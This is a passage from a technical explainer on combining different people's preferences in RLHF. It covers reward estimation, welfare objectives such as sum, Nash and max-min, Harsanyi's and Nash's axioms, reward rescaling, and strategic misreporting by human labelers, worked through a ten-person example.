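Training on the true rewards gave 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths. The shared layer closed part of the gap when the minority was small, but in maths it did worse once the minority supplied 15% of the data. Separate rewards did better in maths with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. Mukherjee and colleagues also built a common preference into both tasks, which gave the shared layer a pattern to learn.

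### Estimating only the average reward

A developer with a utilitarian objective can estimate the average reward directly, without learning each group's rewards. The pooled Bradley-Terry fit doesn't recover this average, because it gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues derive the size of the bias for linear rewards when the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution. In that case, the fit averages people's reward weights but counts people less the more predictable their choices are.

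Their formula implies that influence levels off as a person's preferences grow stronger, because the discount and the strength offset each other. This contradicts their conclusion that the most confident people end up with no influence. With one feature of unit variance, a person whose reward weight is 10 has about twice the influence of a person whose weight is 1, whereas a true average would give the first person ten times as much.

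An alternative, the *Sign Estimator*, picks the reward function that agrees with the most individual choices. It counts only whether the chosen response gets the higher reward, not by how much. This recovers the ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for each person who favours a response by some amount more than average, someone else favours it by the same amount less.

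The proof is short. Let $t$ be the average reward difference between two responses, and let a random person's difference be $t+e$, with $e$ distributed symmetrically around zero. The first response's win rate is

$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\sigma(t+e)\big]$$

$g(t)$ increases with $t$, and $g(0) = 1/2$ by symmetry, so the first response wins a majority exactly when its average reward is higher.

Without symmetry, the majority can prefer the option with the lower average reward. If everyone in the ten-person example valued B at 0.9, B would have the higher average reward, but the Sign Estimator would still favor A because seven of the ten choose it. Even when the estimator works, it recovers only the direction of the average reward weights, not their size, so the developer still has to decide how strongly the rewards should count against the KL penalty.

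The estimator replaces the usual loss function and needs no record of who made each comparison. Counting agreements exactly is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training. In theory, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

A test of the Sign Estimator used 200 "digital twins", language-model personas based on long interviews with real people. GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another across 43,834 pairs. With 200,000 sampled comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average reward weights was 41° with the Sign Estimator, compared with 63° with the standard fit. The estimate disagreed with the true average on about 8% of pairs, compared with about 13% for the standard fit. The method assumes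 symmetric preferences and the personas' preferences weren't symmetric, so it tolerates some departure from that assumption. It also beat expectation-maximisation with two, three or five groups. But it estimates only an average, which doesn't show who is worst off, so it doesn't help with a max-min or Nash objective.

### Choosing whom to ask

All of these methods take the comparisons as given, but a developer can also choose which ones to collect. Language models can now predict many people's answers from their profiles, but more accurately for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate a limited number of human labels to correct those predictions.

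The method scores each person by how accurately the training labels represent that person's preferences, and combines the scores in a welfare function. One setting gives extra weight to people who are poorly represented, and another to a group the developer chooses to favour. Three other language models help estimate where the first model's predictions are likely to be wrong. The method then repeatedly buys the label with the largest estimated gain in welfare. Each label helps only one person, and the gains never increase as that person's score rises, so this greedy procedure finds the best set of labels for the estimated objective.

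The main tests used synthetic personas from four regions. The "human" labels, which covered 20% of the comparisons, were the dataset's own synthetic answers, which the researchers had kept hidden. For the African personas, average label accuracy (100 minus a squared-error penalty) was 81.9 with no human labels, 85.5 with human labels for randomly chosen comparisons and 90.4 with the researchers' method. For the worst-represented tenth, the figures were 77.1, 81.8 and 87.5.

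Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the labels and tested how well they predicted people's preferences. When it prioritised the favoured group and the poorly represented, the method recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought. An earlier selection method, BAL-PM, recovered 50–59%, although the absolute difference was only 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 100. In a small blind test, 13 human raters ranked the method's responses about as highly on average as those of a policy trained on all the true labels, but ranked them first less often (27% against 38%). The policies are given each persona's profile, so these tests measure how well they learn individual preferences, not how well one policy settles conflicts.

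The welfare settings strongly affected who received labels. When the objective otherwise counted everyone's gains equally, doubling the weight of a favoured tenth of the personas gave them over a third of the labelling budget and raised their label accuracy by 9 to 10 points. But the effect mostly disappeared in training. In the two regions where the researchers varied the settings, none of their measures of the trained policy's accuracy for people in the training data changed by more than 0.13 points, while choosing labels by their method instead of at random improved accuracy by at least 0.37 points. Most of the benefit came from finding wrong predictions, and little came from deciding whose errors mattered most.

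## Which policy does each welfare objective choose?

Once a developer has estimated each person's rewards, they must decide how to weigh gains to some people against losses to others. In the ten-person example, the three standard objectives lead to different policies. Maximising the sum of returns means always answering A, maximising the minimum return means always answering B, and maximising the product means answering A some of the time and B the rest.

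### One family of objectives

Zhong and colleagues treat all three objectives as cases of the *power mean*. For $N$ people with positive expected returns $J_i(\pi)$, it is

$$W_\alpha(\pi)=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i(\pi)^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha},\qquad \alpha\le 1$$

At $\alpha=1$ the power mean is the average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, or Nash welfare, which ranks them as the product does. As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. Lower values of $\alpha$ give more influence to low returns. If two people have returns of 1 and 0.25, the power mean is 0.625 at $\alpha=1$, 0.5 at $\alpha=0$, 0.4 at $\alpha=-1$, and 0.25 in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity.

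Six axioms single out this family. Raising someone's return is an improvement, and swapping returns between people makes no difference. People who get the same return from two policies don't affect how those policies are ranked. Small changes in returns have small effects. Multiplying everyone's returns by the same number doesn't change the ranking of policies, and moving some return from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse.

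Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, change one of these axioms. They require the ranking to stay the same when everyone's rewards rise by the same constant, instead of by the same factor. The result is a log-sum-exp family:

$$L_\gamma(r)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\gamma r_i}\right)$$

This formula gives the average reward at $\gamma=0$ and approaches the minimum as $\gamma$ falls towards minus infinity. It favours equality only when $\gamma$ is negative. At zero, transfers between people don't change its value, and above zero it favours people who already have higher rewards. The product of the rewards is not a member of this family, but the formula is the logarithm of a power mean of $e^{r_i}$. Maximising the sum of people's rewards is therefore the same as maximising the Nash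 welfare, or product, of their exponentiated rewards.

*Leximin* refines the max-min objective. It compares two policies by their worst-off person, then breaks a tie by the second worst-off, and so on. Suppose an eleventh person joins the example and gets 0.5 from every response. A coin flip between A and C gives everyone 0.5, while B gives the original ten people 0.6 each and the eleventh 0.5. The minimum is 0.5 in both cases, so the max-min objective ranks them equally, even though B is better for ten people and worse for nobody. Leximin chooses B. Park and colleagues call their limiting case "leximin-based", but it is the plain minimum, so it doesn't break such ties either.

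### Solving the ten-person example

Let $u$ be the return of each of the seven people who like A best and $v$ the return of each of the three who like C best. Switching from always A to always B lowers $u$ by 0.4, a total loss of 2.8, and raises $v$ by 0.6, a total gain of 1.8. Maximising the sum therefore selects A, while maximising the minimum selects B, because it is the only policy that gives everyone 0.6.

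The product takes a little calculus. A policy that answers B with probability $q$ and A otherwise has $u=1-0.4q$ and $v=0.6q$. Maximising $u^7v^3$ is the same as maximising its logarithm, $7\log(1-0.4q)+3\log(0.6q)$, whose slope is

$$\frac{3}{q}-\frac{2.8}{1-0.4q}$$

The slope is zero at $q=0.75$. Moving from B towards C instead only lowers the product, so the best policy answers A a quarter of the time and B three-quarters of the time.

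| Policy | Return of each of the seven | Return of each of the three | Sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | **7** | 0 | 0 |
| 25% A, 75% B | 0.70 | 0.45 | 6.25 | **0.613** | 0.45 |
| Always B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.600 | **0.6** |
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture scores only slightly higher than always answering B on Nash welfare. A developer who considers only deterministic policies would choose B, which would lower the geometric mean by about 2% but leave the three people considerably better off.

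Other values of $\alpha$ give policies between A and B. The same calculation gives $u/v=(14/9)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ for the best policy, which answers B 54% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$ and 87% at $\alpha=-1$. The log-sum-exp family, applied to expected returns, fixes the difference between $u$ and $v$ instead of their ratio. At $\gamma=-1$ the difference is 0.44, and the policy answers B 56% of the time.

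### Counting people or counting groups

The comparisons above count each person once. If each *group* counts once instead, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1 for A and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for B, so B has the higher sum. B also has the higher product and the higher minimum. In this example, whether we count people or groups matters at least as much as which objective we use.

Group counting gives each of the three people 7/3 times the influence of each of the seven. It also makes the result depend on how people are divided into groups. If the three people were split into two groups (for example, two who like long caveats and one who likes short ones), the sum would become $u+2v$ without any change in anyone's preferences. C would then win with 2, against 1.8 for B and 1 for A.

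When each person counts once, the objectives respond very differently to the size of the minority. Let $s$ be the share of people who like C best.

| Share who like C best | Sum | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A | 2.5% B, otherwise A | B |
| 10% | A | 25% B, otherwise A | B |
| 30% | A | 75% B, otherwise A | B |
| 45% | B | B | B |

The sum gives B zero probability until the minority's share $s$ reaches 40%, then switches entirely to B. Nash welfare gives B a probability of $2.5s$ up to that point, so the minority's return grows in proportion to its size. The max-min objective chooses B even if only one person in a million dissents.

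### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns lotteries, and a policy is a lottery over responses. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory, so a number for each outcome, averaged over the probabilities, reproduces the ranking.
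2. The overall ranking, which belongs to a planner or an impartial observer, obeys expected utility theory too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

The planner therefore maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights. If two lotteries give everyone the same expected utilities, the third assumption makes the planner indifferent between them, so the planner's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages everyone's utilities and the planner's as well. A function that preserves averages like this must be a weighted sum plus a constant, and the third assumption makes the weights positive.

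The max-min and Nash objectives, applied to expected returns, violate the second assumption. An expected utility maximiser who is indifferent between two outcomes must value a coin flip between them the same as either one. But max-min gives a score of 0 to always choosing A and to always choosing C, and 0.5 to a coin flip between them. Nash welfare likewise rates the mixture of A and B above either one alone.

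The problem may lie with the assumption rather than the objectives. Greaves notes that critics, including the economist Peter Diamond, have questioned whether an impartial ranking must obey expected utility theory. Fairness is an obvious reason to doubt that it must, since a coin flip gives both groups a chance, including the three who would have none if the policy always answered A.

A developer can keep the second assumption by aggregating earlier. Park and colleagues apply their formula to each response, combining everyone's rewards for that response into one number, and then maximise the expected value of that number. The order of these steps matters for the product but not for the average. Under the product, A and C both score 0 because each gives somebody a reward of 0, so the best policy always produces B instead of the mixture.

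This approach can violate the third assumption. Suppose B were worth 0.4 to everyone. The minimum reward would be 0.4 for B and 0 for A and C, so a model scored response by response would always answer B, even though a coin flip between A and C would give all ten people 0.5 on average. An egalitarian might accept this, because someone gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. That defence seems weaker for a chatbot that answers similar prompts thousands of times, since each user's good and bad answers largely even out. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) introduces the power mean response by response, but the objective it optimises uses expected returns, which avoids the problem.

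The theorem leaves the weights open, and equal weights make sense only if everyone's utilities are on a comparable scale. Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. Suppose B gives everyone 75% of the benefit of their favourite response, but these ten people enjoy taking chances and so rate B the same as a 60% chance of their favourite. Adding utilities then favours A by 7 to 6, while adding benefits favours B by 7.5 to 7.

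Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" and "happiness" did not settle how much better one outcome is than another. She argues that Harsanyi therefore had no precise quantity of well-being to miss, and that he proposed a reasonable way to settle the question. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead start with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk and assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then yields a weighted version of the original utilitarian sum.

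Applying Harsanyi's theorem to reward models raises a further problem, because the theorem needs utilities that predict how people rank gambles. Aouad and colleagues cite the theorem to justify taking the population's average utility as their target. But they infer utilities from noisy choices between single responses, which don't show whether those utilities would also predict how people rank gambles.

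### Nash's argument for the product

John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), asked what two people should agree on when each of them can walk away. A bargaining problem consists of the utility pairs they could reach together and a *disagreement point* $(d_1,d_2)$, which is what they get if they fail to agree. The online reference page *Nash bargaining solution* lists Nash's four axioms:

- The solution is Pareto optimal.
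- If the problem is symmetric, both people get the same.
- Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement.
- If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to maximise $(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$. To prove this, we can rescale both people's utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the pair with the largest product is (1, 1). No possible pair then lies above the line $u_1+u_2=2$, because the set of possible pairs is convex and mixing such a pair with (1, 1) would give a larger product. The set therefore fits inside a symmetric set that lies on or below that line. Symmetry and Pareto optimality select (1, 1) from the larger set, and by the fourth axiom it remains the choice in the original one.

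The third axiom is attractive when nobody knows how to compare people's reward scales. But where each person's scale puts zero doesn't affect the result only because the disagreement point shifts along with the utilities. A developer has to supply that point, and there is no obvious outcome if ten chatbot users fail to agree. The choice of disagreement point makes a large difference in the example.

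| Each person's fallback | Fallback returns ($u$, $v$) | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| Their least favourite response | (0, 0) | 75% B, 25% A |
| The favourite of a randomly chosen person | (0.7, 0.3) | 57.5% B, 42.5% A |
| A model that gives each response a third of the time | (0.53, 0.53) | 97% B, 3% A |

Leaving out the disagreement point is still a choice, because it sets everyone's fallback to a reward of zero. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to all rewards to keep every return positive. In the ten-person example, adding 1.8 or more to everyone's rewards makes "always A" the policy with the highest product, and it already has the highest sum. Nash welfare protects the minority only if zero is close enough to the minority's reward under the majority's preferred policy.

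The axioms are also open to dispute. Kibris (2008), a survey of bargaining theory, points out that an axiom need not be desirable in every application. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's fourth axiom with the requirement that a person should not lose out when the options improve in that person's favour. They proved that a different solution from Nash's is the only one to satisfy the resulting four axioms.

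### Rawls's argument for the worst-off

In Harsanyi's second argument, an observer chooses without knowing which member of society they will be. With an equal chance of being any of the ten people, the observer expects 0.7 from A, 0.6 from B and 0.3 from C, and so picks A. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but thought that people behind it would follow maximin, choosing the option with the best worst case, which here is B. Greaves calls maximin a highly non-standard decision theory, and it is hard to defend as a general rule for choices under risk, since it would forbid crossing a road for any ordinary reward. Rawls's case is more plausible when the stakes are high and the choice binds people for life. Rawls was also comparing people's shares of goods such as income and liberties, not how well their preferences are satisfied.

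That difference matters because some preferences are hard to satisfy. If an eleventh person joins who gets 0 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.3 from C, the max-min policy answers C 57% of the time and B the rest. This raises the newcomer's return from 0.2 to 0.26 but cuts that of each of the seven from 0.6 to 0.26. In effect, one person who is hard to please determines the policy. Maximizing the sum still gives A, and the Nash policy's share of B rises only moderately, from 75% to 91%.

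Rescaling everyone's rewards so that their favourite option scores 1 would prevent this case, but only because the newcomer would no longer count as badly off. Another defence is to take the minimum over large groups instead of individuals, as Chakraborty and colleagues do in their max-min training. One person with unusual preferences then has little effect, but so does anyone who is badly off within a well-off group.

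Some of the conflict between the objectives disappears if the model can ask a question before it answers. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models two clusters of users with opposite tastes on a list of yes-or-no features. Each user has a small chance of departing from their cluster's taste on any given feature. With ten features, a 10% chance of departing and 70% of users in the larger cluster, following the larger cluster's tastes satisfies its members on 9 features on average and the other users on 1. Splitting the features evenly between the two clusters' tastes satisfies users in both clusters on 5 on average.

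In this setup, asking a user a question reveals their taste on one feature but reduces their benefit by the value of one satisfied feature. If the model asks one question and then follows the preferences of the cluster that the answer points to, users in each cluster get an average net benefit of 7.38. This gives a higher average than the majority's policy (6.6) and a higher minimum than the even split, but the larger cluster gets 1.62 less than under the majority's policy.

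### Which properties each objective keeps

In the table below, *anonymity* means that swapping two people's returns makes no difference. An objective is *averse to inequality* if it favours moving some return from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions or changing the total. It is *separable* if people whose returns are the same under two policies have no influence on which policy ranks higher.

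| | Sum | Nash | Max-min | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimal | Yes | Yes, if some policy gives everyone a positive return | Some optimal policies may not be | Yes |
| Anonymous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Averse to inequality | No, indifferent | Yes | Only if the minimum rises | Yes |
| Sensitive to group size | Yes, with sudden switches | Yes, gradually | No | Only in breaking ties |
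| Separable | Yes | Yes, for positive returns | No | Yes |

Max-min isn't separable. It ranks B above the coin flip without the eleventh person, who gets 0.5 from every response, but ties the two when that person is included, even though they have no stake in the choice.

### Every choice also maximises a weighted sum

The objectives lead to different policies, but each of these policies also maximizes some weighted sum of returns, because mixing policies mixes their returns, which makes the set of achievable returns convex.

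A policy that maximises a smooth welfare function $W$ also maximises a weighted sum of people's returns, where each person's weight is the slope of $W$ with respect to their return, measured at that policy. If another policy had a higher weighted sum, mixing in a little of it would raise $W$, which is impossible because $W$ is already at its maximum. In the plot of the example, the line of constant weighted sum through the chosen point is a supporting line, meaning that it touches the triangle without cutting into it.

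For Nash welfare, we can maximize the logarithm of the product of returns. Its slope with respect to each person's return is one divided by that return, so each of the seven gets a weight of 1/0.70 = 1.43 and each of the three gets 1/0.45 = 2.22. The groups' total weights are 10 and 6.67, or 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling to sum to one.

The minimum has no single slope at B, but a similar argument works. The points at which everyone gets more than 0.6 form a convex region that doesn't overlap the triangle, so a straight line separates the two. Several lines work, because B maximises the weighted sum whenever the seven have a total weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Always answering A is best when their total weight is at least 0.6, and under the ordinary sum it is 0.7.

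The weights don't always determine the policy. With weights of exactly 0.6 and 0.4, A and B both score 0.6, and so does every mixture of them, so the Nash mixture is only one of many optimal policies. If the first weight were 0.61, the best policy would be to always choose A, and at 0.59 it would be to always choose B. A KL penalty removes the tie, because a given reward function then has exactly one optimal policy.

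Xiong and Singh argue that linear aggregation rules out policies that favour the worst-served objective. That is true when the weights are fixed in advance. Some weights would have worked for B, but nobody knows which ones before solving the problem. Xiong and Singh's own method handles non-linear objectives by solving a series of linear ones with changing weights.

The result depends on allowing random policies. Suppose B were worth 0.45 to everyone and the model had to give the same response every time. B would have the highest minimum of the three responses, but no weights would select it, since A or C scores at least 0.5 under any weights.

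It also depends on people agreeing about the facts. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that a claim is true, Bob is 90% sure it is false, and the system will find out before it acts. A policy that serves Ann if the claim is true and Bob if it is false gives each of them an expected return of 0.9 by their own beliefs, compared with 0.5 if a coin flip decides whom to serve. No fixed weights on their rewards properly describe this policy. Each person's weight has to be multiplied by the probability that person gave to what happened, so if Ann and Bob start with equal weights and the claim turns out to be true, Ann's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proved a general version in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). Over time, a policy that is Pareto optimal by everyone's own beliefs gives more weight to the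 people whose beliefs better predict what the system observes.

A developer might not want such a policy, since Ann and Bob both approve of it only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about the facts don't deserve the same deference. A developer who accepts this argument would evaluate everyone's returns with one shared set of probabilities, and fixed weights would then be enough.

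## What if rewards are on different scales or are exaggerated?

The policies in the ten-person example depend on the numbers in the reward table, but a developer can't tell from people's choices where each person's zero is or how one person's scale compares with another's. Suppose the developer has the right rewards for the seven people who like A best but the wrong scale or zero for the three who like C best.

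| Error in the three people's rewards | Sum | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 25% A, 75% B | B |
| Doubled | B | 25% A, 75% B | 37.5% A, 62.5% B |
| Increased by 1 | A | A | A |

Doubling the three people's rewards raises B's total from 6 to 7.8 while A's stays at 7, so maximizing the sum now selects B. Under max-min, the same doubling hurts the three. They now appear to get 1.2 from B while the seven get 0.6, so the max-min policy shifts probability from B to A until both groups appear to get 0.75. In their original units, the three people's return falls from 0.6 to 0.375. The Nash policy doesn't change, because doubling three people's returns multiplies the product of returns by eight for every policy.

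Adding 1 to the three people's rewards adds 3 to every policy's total, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest sum. But it makes the three people's rewards look high even when the model always answers A, so both Nash and max-min then choose A. Adding 0.65 is enough to make Nash choose A.

Errors that affect everyone equally do less harm. Multiplying everyone's rewards by the same number doesn't change how a power mean ranks policies, and adding the same constant to everyone's rewards doesn't change how a log-sum-exp objective ranks them. But if each person's rewards are multiplied by a different number, the product is the only power mean whose ranking is unaffected. If a different constant is added to each person's rewards, the sum is the only objective in either family whose ranking is unaffected. Park and colleagues point out that Nash's bargaining formula can handle both kinds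 of error if it subtracts each person's minimum reward before multiplying the rewards together.

### Putting rewards on one scale

Alamdari and colleagues put everyone on the 0-to-1 scale that the example already uses. If person $i$ gets a return of $m_i$ from their worst policy and $M_i$ from their best, the rescaled reward is

$$\tilde R_i=\frac{R_i-m_i}{M_i-m_i}$$

They leave out anyone who is indifferent between all policies, since the formula would divide by zero. Rescaling undoes every error in the table. Economists call maximising the sum of these rescaled rewards *relative utilitarianism*. It assumes that the difference between the best and worst policy matters equally to everyone, so someone who mildly prefers one punctuation style gets as much weight as someone whose health depends on the answers.

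The rescaled rewards also depend on responses that nobody would choose. Suppose the model could give a fourth response, D, worth −1 to each of the three and 0 to each of the seven, so that C is at least as good as D for everyone. D is now the worst response for the three, so their rescaled rewards become 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. The Nash policy moves from 75% B to always answering A, and the max-min policy moves from always answering B to 29% A and 71% B. Both changes hurt the three, because adding D raises their rescaled reward for A from 0 to 0.5. A language model's worst possible response is abuse or gibberish, so a developer has to decide which responses should set the bottom of the scale.

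Another repair divides each person's rewards by their standard deviation over a sample of responses. This relies less on extremes, but it treats everyone's preferences as equally strong within the sample. If the sample contains only A and B, standardising makes the gap between their rewards the same size for everyone. The sum then becomes a majority vote, which A wins by seven to three. A would still win if everyone valued B at 0.9, even though B would then have the higher true total.

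Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, standardises rewards one prompt at a time. It samples several responses to a prompt, measures how many standard deviations each response's reward is from the sample's average, and reinforces those above the average. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and standardise the total, which leaves differences in scale untouched. A variant, GDPO, standardises each reward separately and then adds them. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods for rewards such as correctness and brevity, but the arithmetic is the same when the rewards belong to people. If everyone values B at 0.9 and the model samples two As and two Bs, GRPO reinforces B but GDPO reinforces A. If the sample also includes one C, GDPO puts B ahead too.

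SA-MRPO starts from GDPO and gives less weight to rewards whose average is already close to the maximum. It beat GDPO on correctness, the harder objective, in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths benchmarks. If each reward came from a different person, SA-MRPO would favour the people the model currently serves badly, which is closer to Nash or max-min than to the sum. But a low average doesn't always mean the reward can be improved, so a person whom nothing satisfies would keep a large weight.

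Standardising by prompt also assumes that every prompt matters equally to a person. Someone who cares a lot about medical advice and hardly at all about jokes gets the same influence over both. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) instead standardise by the past rewards of people with similar preferences, which preserves differences in importance between prompts. With a Qwen3-8B model, this raised accuracy at predicting which of four films a user would watch next from 63.8% to 65.8%. In their setup, GRPO compares responses written for the same user, so it already allows for some users being harder to please, although the researchers argue that its normalisation favours majority preferences. The model also sees each user's profile, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to compromise between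 users.

A developer can also subtract each person's return under the reference policy, so that the objective measures gains from fine-tuning. This gives everyone the same zero point but doesn't put their rewards on the same scale, and it assumes the reference policy is a fair starting point. Suppose the reference policy answers A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, which gives each of the seven people a return of 0.74 and each of the three 0.34. Maximising the smallest gain then leads to 40% A and 60% B. Everyone gains 0.02, but the three end up with 0.36 instead of the 0.6 they would get under ordinary max-min. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a more neutral baseline, a random choice between the two available responses.

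None of these repairs shows how much people really care. Rules that use only the order in which people rank policies avoid the problem, but they discard any information in the data about how strong those preferences are.

### Who gains by exaggerating?

People may also distort their rewards on purpose, and in RLHF they can do this without choosing a response they like less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a reward difference of 1 picks the better response 73% of the time. If they pick it 88% of the time instead, the fitted difference doubles. When the developer maximises the sum, the three can raise their return from 0 to 0.6 by choosing more consistently. One of them could get the same result alone by tripling their own rewards.

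Under max-min, people can gain by understating their rewards. If the seven halve their reported rewards, they look worse off, so their true return rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

Rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 prevents both tricks, but people can still misstate the value of B.

| Objective | Misreport | Return of each of the seven | Return of each of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The three value B at 1 | 1 → 0.60 | 0 → 0.60 |
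| Nash | The seven value B at 0.45 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.45 → 0.33 |
| Max-min | The seven value B at 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.52 |

Under the sum, the three gain by overstating how much they like the compromise, B. Under Nash and max-min, the seven gain by understating how much they like it. In this example, the three can't gain by lying under Nash, but under max-min they can also gain by understating how much they like B. If both groups do this, a coin flip between A and C appears better than B, and everyone gets 0.5 instead of 0.6. The result is also the coin flip if only the seven lie under max-min but go too far and claim that B is worth nothing to them.

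Park and colleagues give an example in which one person overrides any number of others. Each labeler reports how to divide probability between two answers, and the rule takes the lowest number reported for each answer, then rescales the two to add up to 1. One labeler wants a 60–40 split and everyone else wants 20–80. Honest reports produce a split of about 33–67, but if the lone labeler reports roughly 87–13, the result is the 60–40 split they want.

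People have many opportunities to exaggerate in language-model training, because a penalty for moving away from the reference policy leaves every response with some chance of being produced. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) study groups that report normalised, non-negative rewards to a developer who maximises the sum minus such a penalty. If a group values even its least favourite response above zero, and doesn't value all responses equally, it can always gain by reporting a lower value for that response, whatever the other groups report. If its lowest value is already zero, it can still gain by misreporting in most cases.

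Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how much damage a single labeler can do. For example, one labeler might very slightly like a response that nobody else values at all, and that response might also have a lot of some irrelevant feature, such as rhyme. By pretending to love rhyme, the labeler can make the sum select this response over one that is much better for everyone else, so the group loses almost everything for the sake of the labeler's tiny gain. This example depends on scale, because with $k$ labelers the liar reports reward weights $k-1$ times as large as anyone else's true weights. Limiting each person's range of rewards would therefore make this particular attack much weaker.

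### What strategyproof rules give up

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule doesn't use chance, can select at least three options and must handle every possible set of rankings, it is strategyproof only if one person dictates the result. Gibbard then showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one person's ranking or chooses between two fixed options. If the rule must also pick any option that everyone ranks first, only *random dictatorship* remains, which draws a person at random and follows that person's first choice.

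Wojtowicz and colleagues use an older result to explain what strategyproof rules have in common. Other people's reports alone determine the menu of policies available to each person, and the rule chooses the policy on that menu that the person's own report ranks highest. Summing rewards violates this in the ten-person example. One of the three can get B by tripling their reported rewards, so B is on that person's menu, yet an honest report gets them A.

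Under random dictatorship, a person's report matters only if the draw selects that person, in which case an honest report gets them their favourite answer. In the example, the rule picks A 70% of the time and C 30%.

| Policy | Return of each of the seven | Return of each of the three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0.70 | 0.30 | 5.80 |
| Nash, with honest reports | 0.70 | 0.45 | 6.25 |

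If everyone reports honestly, the Nash policy is better than random dictatorship for the three and no worse for the seven. Random dictatorship never answers B, because B is nobody's first choice, so the three get a third less return than under the Nash policy. If the seven exploited the Nash rule as in the earlier table, the three would get 0.33, only slightly more than random dictatorship gives them.

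The loss can be much larger when people's first choices differ more. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and nothing to anyone else, and all value the same second choice at 0.99. The second choice has a total value of 9.9, but random dictatorship always picks one person's favourite, which has a total value of 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples like this to argue that, with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total.

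Their proof for rules that use chance has a gap. A developer could draw a person at random and then flip a coin between that person's top two responses. This rule is also strategyproof, and it would choose the shared compromise half the time. But it fails just as badly if everyone ranks the compromise third, so the general pessimism seems justified in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss from random dictatorship has no upper limit when a few people care intensely and a large majority mildly disagrees, although the losses they measured on real preferences were limited.

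A developer doesn't need to keep a separate model for each possible dictator. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards and prompts that each offer two responses, a single model that randomizes its responses can reproduce the lottery's average effect on everyone, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. They also find that ordinary RLHF does this when people choose without noise, the mix of labelers is the same for every prompt, the model faces the same prompts in use as in training, and it chooses between responses with the probabilities that the fitted rewards predict. A small KL coefficient breaks the last condition because it turns a predicted 70–30 split into a near-certain choice of the favored response.

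Deciding each prompt separately by majority vote is also strategyproof when each prompt offers two responses. The vote counts only which response people prefer, so nobody gains by overstating how strongly they prefer it. But this also means the majority wins even when the minority cares far more.

### Taking the median of people's rewards

The impossibility theorems assume that people could have any preferences. If the options lie on a single line and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite, choosing the median favourite is strategyproof. Someone to the left of the median can't pull it further left by claiming a more extreme position. In the example, the responses lie on a line from blunt to heavily qualified, and the median favourite is A.

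Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt this idea to reward models with several known features.

1. Fit each labeler's feature weights to that labeler's comparisons, and draw a confidence set around them.
2. Take the median across labelers for each feature separately, using every combination of weights in the confidence sets.
3. Choose the policy with the highest return under the least favourable of these medians.

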